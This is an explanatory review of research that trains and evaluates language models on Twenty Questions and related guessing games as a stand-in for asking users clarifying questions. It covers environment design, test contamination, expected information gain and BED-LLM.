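# Guessing games as training tasks for finding out what a user wants

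## The guessing game and the user's unstated goal

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object or a person, and the other asks up to twenty yes-or-no questions and then has to name it. In the last few years, the game has become a training exercise for large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The model plays many games as the questioner, and a training procedure adjusts it to win more often. Researchers usually do this because they want an assistant that can do intent elicitation, which means asking questions to find out what a user wants when the request leaves it unclear.

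Two exchanges show why someone might connect guessing games with finding out what a user wants. *The Entity-Deduction Arena* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2023) prints a game in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, asks questions to identify a secret object, a printer. GPT-4 asks whether the object is alive (no), whether it is man-made (yes), whether it fits in one hand (yes, which is odd for a printer) and whether it is electronic (yes). Later answers establish that it stores information and has to do with work. GPT-4 guesses a keyboard, then a mouse, then a printer, and wins.

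The other exchange starts with a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast, an example from *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026). The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table matters much more than the food, but the user hasn't mentioned a catalogue. Suppose the assistant asks what the picture is for, learns about the catalogue, and asks about the table, and then the user loses patience and wants to see a picture.

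In both the guessing game and a user's request, someone has information that the model lacks. The model can ask only a few questions, because of the game's rules or the user's patience. It must then give a name or a picture, and the quality of that answer depends largely on the replies it got.

### How a model learns from playing

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text and writes by picking one continuation after another. In a guessing game, the model is a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the next question or guess. An episode is one complete game, from the first question to the final guess or the turn limit.

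Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The policy plays many episodes, each episode receives a score (the reward), and the training procedure changes the numbers inside the model so that actions from high-scoring episodes become more probable. Nobody tells the model which questions are good. What training tries to raise is the average score over all secrets, which Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, use as their measure of performance. In symbols it is

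$$J(\pi) = \frac{\bar{R}_1 + \bar{R}_2 + \dots + \bar{R}_N}{N}$$

where π is the policy, N the number of secrets, and each R̄ the score that the policy gets on average when it plays for one particular secret. If a win scores one and a loss zero, this is simply the success rate, the share of episodes in which the questioner finds the secret in time.

The score in a guessing game is a verifiable reward, meaning that a program can compute it by comparing the guess with a known answer. If the secret is "printer", the guesser wins when the guess contains that word. A program can't score the breakfast picture this way unless somebody has first written down everything the user wanted.

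Reinforcement learning works only if the model already wins occasionally. If every episode scores zero, there is no better episode to reinforce. Researchers therefore often begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example conversations by raising the probability of the questioner's words in them. Auzina and colleagues first fine-tuned on 8,918 example turns from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. Their smaller model then won about one game in ten, which was enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

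### Why ordinary conversation teaches little asking

A model trained on much of the public web has read an enormous number of questions, but it still needs training in how to ask them. Auzina and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a question on a web forum rarely shows what its writer already knew or believed. How useful a question is depends on what the person asking it already knows or believes, so a question that settles the matter for one person may tell another nothing new.

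*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models in dialogues that contained ambiguous expressions, and found that the people did not commonly ask for clarification. Most of the ambiguity looked like a deliberate way to keep the conversation short, and the study did not measure whether a question would have helped, so the result does not prove that people ask too little. But a model that closely imitates human dialogue will have few clarifying questions to learn from.

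Chat assistants are further trained on preference labels, which record which of two replies is better. These labels usually cover a single turn. That works for an answer, which can be judged on its own, but the benefit of a clarifying question appears only in the next turn. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) tested labels that cover two turns, and models trained on them did better at question answering with clarification than models trained on single-turn labels. Assistants therefore ask too few clarifying questions partly because of how developers score conversations, and some of this can be fixed without a guessing game.

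Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, rule out practice on real users as a main source of data because an untrained model's mistakes would harm those users. They propose synthetic interaction instead, and the guessing game suits this well. A list of nouns supplies the secrets, a second language model can play the answerer, and a program checks the final guess. Each game runs for up to twenty turns, so the model practises keeping track of a long exchange. Auzina and colleagues did their reinforcement learning with 1,000 secrets on two graphics processors, one for the model in training and one for the simulated answerer.

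### From fixed question lists to language models

Robin Burgener's 1988 computer version of the game relied on a table that recorded how relevant each question was to each object. In 2018, two groups with ties to Microsoft replaced such hand-tuned rules with reinforcement learning.

*Playing 20 Question Game with Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that had a list of 1,000 famous people, a fixed list of 500 questions, and a record of how thousands of players had answered those questions. The program's belief was a probability for each person. After every answer, the program multiplied each probability by the share of past players who had given that answer about that person. A small neural network, the policy, took the belief as input and produced a probability of asking each of the 500 questions.

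The program gained thirty points for a win and lost thirty for a loss. It got no points for questions before the end, so a good question and a useless one received the same immediate reward. The group added a second network that learned to estimate a reward for each question, which raised the win rate against simulated players from 89% to 94%. In 1,000 games against real people, the program found the secret only 75.9% of the time, about eighteen points less often than against simulated players. An older system based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, managed 71.3%. Real players sometimes give wrong answers, which the simulator hardly ever did, and Hu and colleagues attribute their program's lead over the older system to its tolerance of such mistakes.

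In *Learning-to-Ask*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2018) used the game for a different purpose, to collect facts. If the secret is Bill Gates and the player answers yes to "Does the character work for Microsoft?", the program learns that Gates works for Microsoft. Their program used seventeen questions to find the person and the last three to fill gaps in its database. When it used all twenty to find the person, it won 85% of games with 500 possible people and 62% with 10,440, compared with 52% and 29% for an entropy-based method. All of these games were against simulated players.

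Neither group claimed to be teaching a machine to understand what users want, and their designs would hardly have allowed it. A policy that chooses among 500 questions about celebrities has no questions that apply to a breakfast table. Language models, by contrast, write their own questions, and the same model can both play a game and handle a request, so it began to make sense to ask whether skill at one carries over to the other.

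### The game as a stand-in for user intent

Zhang and colleagues at Apple made the connection explicit in 2023. They argued that language models handle clear questions well and unclear ones badly. An assistant facing an unclear request has to judge where the conversation stands and ask for what is missing, all in few turns. This is hard to measure directly. A game in which the model must deduce an unknown entity has a clear result and requires the same abilities: keeping track of the answers, planning the next question and reasoning towards a guess.

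Their game used two sets of secrets, *Things* (980 objects, animals, foods and so on) and *Celebrities* (98 names), with 30 of each held back for testing. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, played the answerer and could reply yes, no or maybe (for celebrities, "dunno" instead of maybe). A win within five turns scored 1, and each further turn took off 0.02, so a win on the twentieth turn scored 0.70. The researchers also recruited 108 volunteers to play as questioners. They trained Vicuna, an open model included in the table below, in two sizes, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

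| Questioner | Success rate, *Things* | Success rate, *Celebrities* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49% | 59% |
| Claude-2 | 29% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 41% |
| Human volunteers | 24% | 31% |
| Vicuna 13B | 20% | 36% |
| Vicuna 13B after reinforcement learning | 31% | 35% |
| Vicuna 7B | 11% | 5% |
| Vicuna 7B after imitating GPT-3.5 | 20% | 21% |
| Vicuna 7B after reinforcement learning | 15% | 9% |

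The headline result was that GPT-4 outperformed people, but I would not rely on it. The volunteers were unpaid, and some may not have played seriously, since one of the human games in the appendix opens with a question about the meaning of life. The results also depended on the list of secrets. The revised version of the study, *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2024), used new lists with 100 test secrets in each, and GPT-4 guessed 31% of the things and 50% of the celebrities.

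A more informative experiment swapped players just before the last turn. On *Celebrities*, GPT-4 averaged 0.48 playing alone and Vicuna 7B averaged 0.04. When GPT-4 asked the questions and Vicuna made only the final guess, the score was 0.19. When Vicuna asked and GPT-4 guessed, it was 0.06. GPT-4 did little better than Vicuna alone when it had to guess from the answers to Vicuna's questions, which supports the idea that the game tests questioning and not only general knowledge. GPT-4's questions helped Vicuna, but it still scored well below GPT-4 playing alone.

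Zhang and colleagues trained models with both imitation and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used only secrets from *Things*, with the game score as the main reward and a small bonus for questions answered with yes. The larger Vicuna gained eleven points on *Things*, mostly on secrets that the untrained model already found occasionally. On *Celebrities* its success rate went from 36% to 35% and its average score from 0.27 to 0.29, a difference well within the noise. A small Vicuna that had imitated only games about *Things* went from 5% to 19% on *Celebrities*, but the standard deviation over five repetitions was 20 points, as large as the result itself. A model that had imitated only celebrity games got worse at *Things*.

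The revised paper calls the game a "proxy task" and a first step, and acknowledges in its limitations section that the game covers a narrow part of planning. Its opening figure shows how much the game's resemblance to a user's request depends on which request is chosen. One user in the figure is trying to remember the title of a film, which is very close to Twenty Questions because the film exists and the user will recognise it. Another wants to hear a song by a band but has no particular song in mind.

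### Better at the game, or better at asking people

Since 2025, researchers have moved from using the game to test how well models ask questions to using it to teach them to ask better ones. Tajwar and colleagues trained models on ten kinds of task, including Twenty Questions, Wordle, Battleship and a simulated customer-service desk, hoping the models would learn a general habit of gathering information and use it on tasks outside the training set. Auzina and colleagues trained on Twenty Questions alone with a similar hope. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, reward each question for its expected information gain (roughly, how much uncertainty it should remove) and call the game "a useful proxy" for learning skills that may transfer. They cite the Apple group for the point that winning takes planning.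 The swap experiment supports that point but doesn't show whether the planning helps outside the game.

Papers on this subject can conflate two claims. The first is that training on the game makes a model better at the game, including with secrets that did not appear in the training games. The second is that the same training makes the model better at finding out what people want. Zhang and colleagues tested only the first claim. Moving from *Things* to *Celebrities* only changes the list of secrets, and the larger model's success rate did not improve there. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that, for methods that change the model's weights, it "remains to be seen" whether the model gains a general skill or merely fits its task.

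The second claim needs a different kind of test. Researchers could give a model requests from people who have left something important unsaid, both before and after game training, and compare what those people get with what they wanted. Tests with simulated customers and patients come closer to this than tests with a new list of nouns, but the simulated person is usually another language model with written instructions.

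## How the game is built as a training environment

A training environment is a program that takes a model's action, returns a result and eventually produces a score. In Twenty Questions, the program must supply the other player and a referee. Auzina and colleagues published their prompts and several complete games, so their version is the easiest to follow from beginning to end.

### One episode, step by step

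The program draws a secret from a list of common nouns, such as "honeycrisp", a variety of apple. It then sends the questioner a prompt containing an explanation of the game, a note that the secret comes from the most frequent nouns in English, and an instruction to ask a single yes-or-no question without commentary. In the published honeycrisp game, a model with 4 billion parameters first asks whether the word is a concrete object.

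The program passes this question to the answerer, a second language model that training does not change. The answerer's prompt contains the secret, the earlier questions and the new one. The answerer can write two short sentences of reasoning and then must choose one of five replies: Yes, No, Invalid, Repeated or Finished. Invalid is for gibberish or several questions in one turn, and Finished means the questioner has named the secret. The program adds the question and the one-word reply to the transcript, which goes into the questioner's next prompt and is the questioner's only memory of the game.

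The answer to the model's tenth question narrowed the secret to an apple, a pear or an orange. The model then asked about bananas, grapes, peaches and pineapples, which that answer had already ruled out. On its nineteenth question, it asked whether the fruit was a honeycrisp, a McIntosh or a cider apple, and the answerer replied "Finished". Auzina and colleagues permit such indirect guesses, although naming several candidates at once makes it easier to win.

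The program scores the transcript after a correct guess or the twentieth turn. The transcript contains both the questioner's and the answerer's words, but training changes only the probabilities of the questioner's words.

Environments differ in what they count as naming the secret. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), an early collection of language tasks for reinforcement learning, used a program that labels parts of speech to check each guess. A guess won only if the secret was the only noun in the question and came at the end. If the secret is "apple", then "Is it an apple?" wins, but "Is it a fruit, such as an apple?" doesn't. With Auzina and colleagues' answerer, both questions end the game, and so does a close variant of the secret, such as "laughter" for "laugh".

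Hartmann and colleagues use the same loop but train on short stretches of play instead of whole games. In each round of training, their model first plays games for 100 randomly drawn secrets, and the program saves the positions. The model then plays eight alternative continuations from a saved position, each up to three turns long. This gives it practice at the middle and end of a game without replaying the opening every time.

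### Choosing the secrets and the rules

The table compares four versions of Twenty Questions. LMRL Gym is the 2023 collection, PAPRIKA is Tajwar and colleagues' training method, ΔBelief-RL is Auzina and colleagues' method, and ASIG (Amortised Sequential Information Gathering) is Hartmann and colleagues'.

| | LMRL Gym | PAPRIKA | ΔBelief-RL | ASIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of secrets | Objects from 17 categories | Topics, in tasks designed with help from GPT-4o-mini | Common English nouns from a Google word corpus | Entities in 20 categories, written by Claude Opus 4.7 |
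| Training secrets | 158 | 1,499 | 341 for imitation, 1,000 for reinforcement learning | 1,000 |
| Separate test secrets | None described | 367 | 433, plus 198 for validation | 100 animals and 100 plants |
| Candidate list shown to the questioner | No | None described | No | No, but the questioner knows the category |
| Permitted answers | Yes, No | Yes, No | Yes, No, Invalid, Repeated, Finished | Yes, No, Correct |
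| Answerer | Small fine-tuned model (the paper names both FLAN-T5-XL and GPT2-medium) | Typically GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
| Turn limit | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

For ΔBelief-RL, the table uses the figures in the main text. The paper's appendix gives 238 validation secrets and 487 test secrets instead.

The questioner's task depends on whether it has a list of candidates. The 2018 program that guessed famous people started with all 1,000 names, so it only had to narrow them down. A model without a list must also think of the candidates, which is closer to the position of an assistant that has no list of everything a user might want. Hartmann and colleagues' version is in between, because a questioner who knows that the secret is a plant can skip the opening questions about whether it is alive or man-made.

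The secrets also have to be words the model can guess sometimes but not always. Auzina and colleagues began with the 10,000 most common nouns and had Grok 3 mini, an xAI model, remove the unsuitable ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash then played 32 games for each remaining word, and the researchers dropped every word it never guessed, which left 4,678. After setting aside words for testing and imitation, they had 3,612 for reinforcement learning. From these they picked 1,000 of medium difficulty for the model they were about to train.

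This kind of selection makes success rates hard to compare between papers. Even within one paper, the choice of secrets can matter more than the training. Before training on the game, Hartmann and colleagues' larger model, with 14 billion parameters, found 35% of the animals but only 12% of the plants. Training raised the rate by about four percentage points for animals and two for plants.

### Keeping test secrets out of training

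If the secrets in the test also appeared in training, a high score may reflect memory instead of good questioning, a problem researchers call contamination. Auzina and colleagues criticize two earlier systems for this, ArCHer (2024) and ARIA (2025), which also trained models through live games of Twenty Questions. They say both systems used a vocabulary of only 157 words and had no separate secrets for validation or testing. LMRL Gym uses 158 objects, so the lists may well have a common origin, though Auzina and colleagues don't say so.

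A short list is a problem because the game then requires far fewer than twenty questions. Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 256 possibilities, so eight well-chosen questions are enough to tell 157 words apart. A model that plays thousands of games with the same words can learn a fixed sequence of questions that identifies each one. It would then win nearly every game on that list but might fail on words outside it, and a test that uses the same words can't reveal this.

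The criticism matters less for LMRL Gym itself, because Abdulhai and colleagues wrote that they wanted to compare reinforcement learning algorithms, not to measure how well models talk to people. A shared list is more acceptable for that comparison, since every algorithm trains on the same words. Results from a shared list would still not show that a model has learned to ask good questions in general.

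In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used the game for this kind of training with Vicuna, keeping separate secrets for testing. Auzina and colleagues nevertheless present ArCHer and ARIA as the only earlier examples.

Separate test secrets differ from the training secrets to varying degrees. Tajwar and colleagues and Auzina and colleagues each split a single collection, so their test words are new but of a familiar kind. Hartmann and colleagues tested on two categories, animals and plants, that were not among the twenty training categories. There is still some overlap, because the training categories include fruit and vegetables. Hartmann and colleagues kept the test words out of training, but they deliberately matched the training set to the test in difficulty by including the animal and plant lists as examples in the prompt Claude used to write the training secrets.

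### Replacing the answerer after training

A model can also adapt too closely to its answerer. Over thousands of games, it may learn which phrasings the answerer tends to answer with yes, or how the answerer treats borderline cases. Auzina and colleagues checked for this after training by testing the 4-billion-parameter model with its usual answerer, Qwen3-14B, and with two much larger ones. They compared it with a version trained only to imitate example games.

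| Answerer in the test | After imitation only | After reinforcement learning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (used in training) | 13.34% | 35.65% | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 17.49% | 31.18% | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.48% | 37.64% | 21.2 |

Auzina and colleagues conclude that success rates remain robust and that the training does not depend on peculiarities of the original answerer. The result with DeepSeek supports this conclusion, but the result with the larger Qwen model supports it less well, since more than a third of the gain from reinforcement learning disappeared. The researchers also switched off some software checks for this test, so the answerer was not the only thing that changed. The starting figure is somewhat uncertain too, because the main results give 33.72% for the 4-billion-parameter model with its usual answerer, while this test gives 35.65%.

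All three answerers are language models, so they probably interpret questions in similar ways. People may differ from them far more than the models differ from each other. The 2018 program did much worse against real players than against its simulator, and this test does not rule out a similar drop here.

### Variants and the skills they add

Real users rarely answer only yes or no. In *Guess My City*, also part of LMRL Gym, the questioner tries to work out the answerer's home city and can ask open questions, for example about a favourite local dish. The answerer replies in a sentence or two without naming the city or country. LMRL Gym used 100 of the world's most populous cities, while Tajwar and colleagues trained on 500 cities and kept another 185 for testing.

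The additional skill is using information that the question did not ask for. Auzina and colleagues print several games in which the secret is Ujjain, a city in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. In one, a comparison model, trained without the group's reward for individual questions, asks whether the city is in Kerala. The answerer says no and adds that the city is in central India, near the river Kshipra. The model still asks about Uttar Pradesh, Bihar, Punjab, Rajasthan and Haryana before it tries Madhya Pradesh, and it needs sixteen turns to finish. The model trained with the group's method asks about temples and pilgrimage sites and needs nine. These single games illustrate the skill but don't show how often either model uses it.

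In a situation puzzle, the answerer describes the strange end of a story, and the questioner asks yes-or-no questions until it can explain what happened. Chinese players call these puzzles "turtle soup", after the dish in a well-known example. The secret is an explanation rather than an object, so the questioner must think of possible causes and test them. A language model usually has to judge the final answer too, because two correct explanations may share almost no words.

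None of the four environments in the table includes situation puzzles, but Tajwar and colleagues' murder mystery resembles one. The model plays a detective who examines objects and questions witnesses before making an accusation. The culprit may be someone who first appears as a witness, so the model must not settle on a suspect too early. There are 203 cases for training and 50 for testing. Since a case has at most five suspects, a model that gets several attempts can easily name the culprit by luck.

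Other variants need only a short program as answerer:

- In Mastermind, the secret is a four-digit code. The model proposes a code, and the program reports how closely it matches. The model has up to twelve guesses and must find a code that fits all the earlier reports at once.
- In Battleship, the model searches a grid for hidden ships, with up to twenty turns. It has to decide when to explore a new area and when to follow up a hit.
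- In Tajwar and colleagues' hidden-rule game, the secret is the rule of a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The model sees examples of the rule at work and proposes a rule. The program then shows what the proposed rule would produce, and the model revises it. There are six turns. The researchers designed this as a simple version of writing code, running it and correcting it.

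A program gives the replies when they follow from fixed rules, and a language model gives them otherwise. A short program can compare two codes or look up a square on a grid, but it can't answer an arbitrary question about a honeycrisp apple, which takes general knowledge and an understanding of the question. Four of Tajwar and colleagues' ten tasks use a language model: Twenty Questions, *Guess My City*, the murder mystery and customer service. The other six use programs, which the researchers found more reliable where fixed rules make them possible.

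The games with the most dependable answers least resemble a conversation. In Mastermind and Battleship, the model's "questions" are digits and grid positions, so it gets no practice in wording a question or interpreting a person's reply. These games may still teach a model to plan its search, which it may not learn from the other games. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a model on all their tasks except Mastermind, its performance at Mastermind barely improved.

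### What the games cost

The game saves effort mainly because no people take part. Training the model and checking it along the way each require thousands of games, which Abdulhai and colleagues considered infeasible with human partners. Nobody has to label individual questions as good or bad, either.

The games also use little text. In the yes-or-no versions, the answerer replies with a single word, and Hartmann and colleagues limit each of the questioner's turns to 128 tokens (words or parts of words). Auzina and colleagues turned off their model's extended reasoning so that a complete game would fit into the memory available for training.

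Training still takes many calls to the two models. Auzina and colleagues play sixteen games for the same secret and compare them. If each game lasts twenty turns, and each turn needs one call to the questioner and one to the answerer, a single secret takes 640 calls. They used two Nvidia H100s, processors built for data centres, and half of that hardware produced the answerer's replies. They don't report how long the training took. To reduce the work, they used LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a much smaller set of added weights. Hartmann and colleagues also used LoRA.

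In 2023, Abdulhai and colleagues saved money by using smaller models to generate most of their games. They had GPT-3.5 play both sides of about 1,000 games, trained two smaller models to imitate the questioner and the answerer, and had these models play another 100,000 games. The smaller questioner found the secret in 31% of those games. A learning algorithm could then train on the stored games without playing new ones.

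Tajwar and colleagues found that playing the games took more compute than updating the model. They generated twenty games for each training task, or a hundred for each Mastermind code, for a total of roughly 250,000 games across the ten kinds of task. They kept only the few games worth learning from, which gave them about 22,500 training examples.

They therefore tried to predict which secrets would be worth playing. They had GPT-4o-mini sort the Twenty Questions secrets into easy, medium and hard, and drew more often from the groups in which the model's results varied most. After three rounds of 250 secrets each, the model trained this way had a success rate 1.4 percentage points higher than one trained on randomly chosen secrets. The gain is small and depends on having sensible difficulty groups.

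Researchers train a model once, whereas some alternatives need extra computation in every game. BED-LLM, a method that doesn't change the model's weights, estimates at each turn how much each of several possible questions would reveal. Hartmann and colleagues found that BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long to play a game as their trained model, which was as fast as the model they had started from.

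These figures don't include the work of building the environment. Tajwar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to help design their tasks, but report that implementing them still took a lot of human effort. They suggest training a language model to generate suitable tasks, which would remove some of that work.

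## How to measure what a question is worth

The result of a game is a poor measure of any single question. The model that found the honeycrisp asked about four fruits it had already ruled out and still won. To compare questions directly, researchers use expected information gain, which measures how much a question should reduce the questioner's uncertainty about the secret. The calculation starts from the questioner's belief, which is the probability it assigns to each possible secret given the answers so far.

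### An example with eight animals

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. If the belief gives secret number i the probability pᵢ, its entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when the questioner is certain of the secret and highest when all secrets are equally likely. For N equally likely secrets, it equals log₂ N bits. A fair coin toss therefore has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among eight equally likely animals has 3.

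The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer a weighted by its probability:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(\text{secret}) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, H(\text{secret} \mid a)$$

The questioner can work this out before it asks, because the formula needs only the probabilities of the answers.

Suppose the answer is equally likely to be a dog, a cat, a horse, a cow, an eagle, a penguin, a shark or a frog, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. "Is it a mammal?" is true of four of them. Either answer leaves four animals, or 2 bits, so the question is worth 1 bit. "Is it a dog?" has a one-in-eight chance of a yes, which would remove all 3 bits. A no leaves seven animals, or 2.81 bits, and so removes only 0.19 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, the two answers remove an average of about 0.54 bits, which is what the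 question is worth.

Mistakes by the answerer lower both figures:

| Question | Answers always right | One answer in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True of four animals out of eight | 1 bit | about 0.53 bits |
| Names a single animal | about 0.54 bits | about 0.25 bits |

If the answerer is wrong 10% of the time, a yes to the mammal question makes the four mammals more likely but doesn't rule out the other animals. Although it splits the animals evenly, the question is then worth slightly less than guessing a single animal would be if every answer were correct. It is still better than the guess, because the same error rate reduces the guess's value by a larger proportion.

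The gain also equals the entropy of the answer minus the entropy the answer would still have for someone who knew the secret. This version of the formula makes the effect of errors easier to see. To the questioner, yes and no are equally likely answers to the mammal question, so the answer has 1 bit of entropy. Someone who knew the secret would still be unsure whether the answerer would make a mistake, which leaves 0.47 bits. The gain is therefore 0.53 bits.

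Neither version accounts for whether the uncertainty matters to the final decision. A different measure, the value of information, covers that.

### Why twenty questions are often too few

A yes-or-no answer can carry at most 1 bit of information. If each question splits the remaining secrets evenly and each answer is correct, twenty questions could distinguish 2²⁰ (1,048,576) secrets, or half that many if the final guess uses the twentieth turn. Fourteen such questions could distinguish Auzina and colleagues' 10,000 nouns, but their trained 4-billion-parameter model lost about two games in three.

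Real games fall short of the ideal for several reasons. Natural questions rarely split the remaining candidates in half, and answerers make mistakes or face questions with no clear answer. A question is worth nothing if it repeats an earlier one or if earlier answers already settle it. A model that isn't given a list of candidates may never think of the right word.

### Estimating the gain without a list

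Without a list of possible secrets, the gain is harder to calculate, because the formula needs a probability for each one. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by having the model write its own list. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing the experiment, in this case the question, that should reveal most about an unknown quantity. In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed using expected information gain to make this choice.

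At every turn, BED-LLM does the following:

1. The model writes a varied list of secrets that fit the answers so far, aiming for at least fifteen.
2. The program checks each candidate against every earlier question. If the model gives the answer actually received a probability below 20% for that candidate, the program discards it. Candidates that survived the previous turn stay on the list, and the model adds more if too few remain.
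3. The model looks at the list and writes fifteen possible questions that would divide it roughly in half.
4. For every combination of candidate and question, the model estimates how probable each answer would be if that candidate were the secret.
5. The program treats the candidates as equally likely, computes the gain of each question and asks the best one.

For yes-or-no questions, the computation in the last step is short. Let pₙ be the probability of a yes if candidate number n is the secret, p̄ the average of these probabilities over all N candidates, and h(p) the entropy of an answer that is yes with probability p. Then

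$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(q) = h(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h(p_n), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for half the candidates and 0.1 for the other half, the estimate is 0.53 bits, the same as for the unreliable answerer above. The program reads these probabilities directly from the model where possible, which makes the estimate less noisy than having the model answer the same question many times.

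Several earlier methods kept only the first term, h(p̄). This assumes that each secret settles the answer, in which case the best question is the one that divides the list most evenly. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the problem with a secret celebrity, a man born in the twentieth century. Whether he is European is hard to predict (0.97 bits) but easy to answer once we know who he is (0.17 bits on average), so the question gains 0.80 bits. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as hard to predict (0.89 bits), but knowing who he is hardly helps (0.88 bits), so the question gains only 0.01 bits. A method that uses only the first term would rate the two questions almost equally. An assistant using such a method to learn someone's taste in films could waste a turn asking about their favourite ice cream.

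The estimate can only be as good as the list. After two answered questions, the researchers asked a model for a famous person 200 separate times, and it kept giving the same few names, such as Vincent van Gogh, so BED-LLM asks for a whole list at once. The lists also contain mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini was told that the secret was a man associated with civil rights, it proposed fifteen people, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, and the filter removed both women.

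Fifteen candidates is a small sample, but the method only needs to rank the questions correctly. In one position, using ten candidates gave the same ranking of five questions as using 85.

### What BED-LLM gains and what it costs

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on three lists of 100 secrets each. The table shows the success rates of two of them: GPT-4o, an OpenAI flagship at the time, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. In the "Reasoning first" column, the model reasons in writing before each question. "Even split" uses BED-LLM's filtered list but picks the question that divides the list most evenly.

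| Model and list | Plain prompting | Reasoning first | Even split | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, animals | 45% | 62% | 83% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, celebrities | 45% | 63% | 63% | 86% |
| GPT-4o, things | 34% | 49% | 40% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, animals | 8% | 19% | 49% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, celebrities | 10% | 16% | 35% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, things | 10% | 10% | 12% | 26% |

BED-LLM came first in all eighteen combinations of model and list. The paper reports an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting. The success rates are not comparable with those of other studies, because the researchers asked for the model's best guess after every turn without counting it as a question, so a model could use all twenty questions and then still name the secret.

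Removing parts of the method shows where the gain comes from. Without the filter, information gain was computed from a list full of impossible candidates, and GPT-4o found only 25% of the animals, compared with 45% with plain prompting. Leaving out the second term of the formula lowered GPT-4o's success rate by five points on animals but 22 on celebrities. In another variant, GPT-4o had to choose the most informative of the same fifteen questions without the formula. It found 70% of the animals and 50% of the celebrities, so it could write good questions but was much worse than the formula at picking the best one.

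Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from Alibaba, took 26 minutes to play through the 100 animals with plain prompting and 2 hours and 29 minutes with BED-LLM, between five and six times as long. Computing the second term adds almost no time, because it uses the same probabilities as the first. The faster variant, in which the model judges the questions itself, took 45 minutes.

Hartmann and colleagues, who use the same estimate as a training reward, found that BED-LLM needed much more computation and was less dependable. With their 14-billion-parameter model, BED-LLM did better than their trained version on plants, but on animals it did substantially worse than even the untrained model. The two groups used different models and lists of animals, so it is hard to know which result is more typical.

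### Questions that pay off later

BED-LLM always picks the best single next question, which can be the wrong choice if a question is useful only in combination with another. Suppose the questioner must find out whether two hidden coins show the same side. Learning that the first coin shows heads leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so the question is worth 0 bits, and so is a question about the second coin. The two answers together show whether the coins match, but a program that looks only one question ahead has no reason to ask about either coin.

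Medicine has many questions of this kind. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built conversations from published diagnostic guidelines. In one, a patient has pelvic pain, and the next examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked questions in the guideline's order gave the right recommendation more often, even among conversations that eventually covered every necessary finding. This is a correlation, and models that know more medicine may be better at both ordering the questions and making the recommendation.

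Planning several questions ahead would address the problem, but the number of possible conversations multiplies with every turn. Choudhury and colleagues say that the ideal strategy would aim to minimise uncertainty at the end of the game, but that computing it is usually infeasible. *CA-BED*, another method that works during play, plans over several turns and allows for ambiguous or incomplete answers.

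### Playing against the hardest secret

Expected information gain is an average, and a strategy that does well on average can do badly on rare secrets. Suppose players choose the dog half the time and the other seven animals equally often. "Is it a dog?" now has an expected information gain of one bit. Asking it first lowers the average number of questions needed to identify the animal from three to about 2.4, but a player who chose the frog may have to answer four.

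This trade is reasonable in a parlour game, but less so when the secrets are diseases instead of animals and the rare one is deadly. In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) therefore treat the secret as chosen by an opponent who wants the search to last as long as possible. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. The questioner's equilibrium strategy gives the lowest average number of questions that it can guarantee whatever the secret is.

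Their smallest example has three secrets, *Oppenheimer*, Alan Turing and *A Beautiful Mind*. The questioner can ask whether the secret has to do with codes, whether it is a film and whether it is a person. The answer to each question is no for exactly one secret (Oppenheimer counts as both a film and a person). A questioner that always starts with the same question needs two questions for two of the three secrets, so the opponent will pick one of those two. If the questioner picks its first question at random, it has a one-in-three chance of finishing after one question, whatever the secret is. The expected number of questions falls from 2 to about 1.67.

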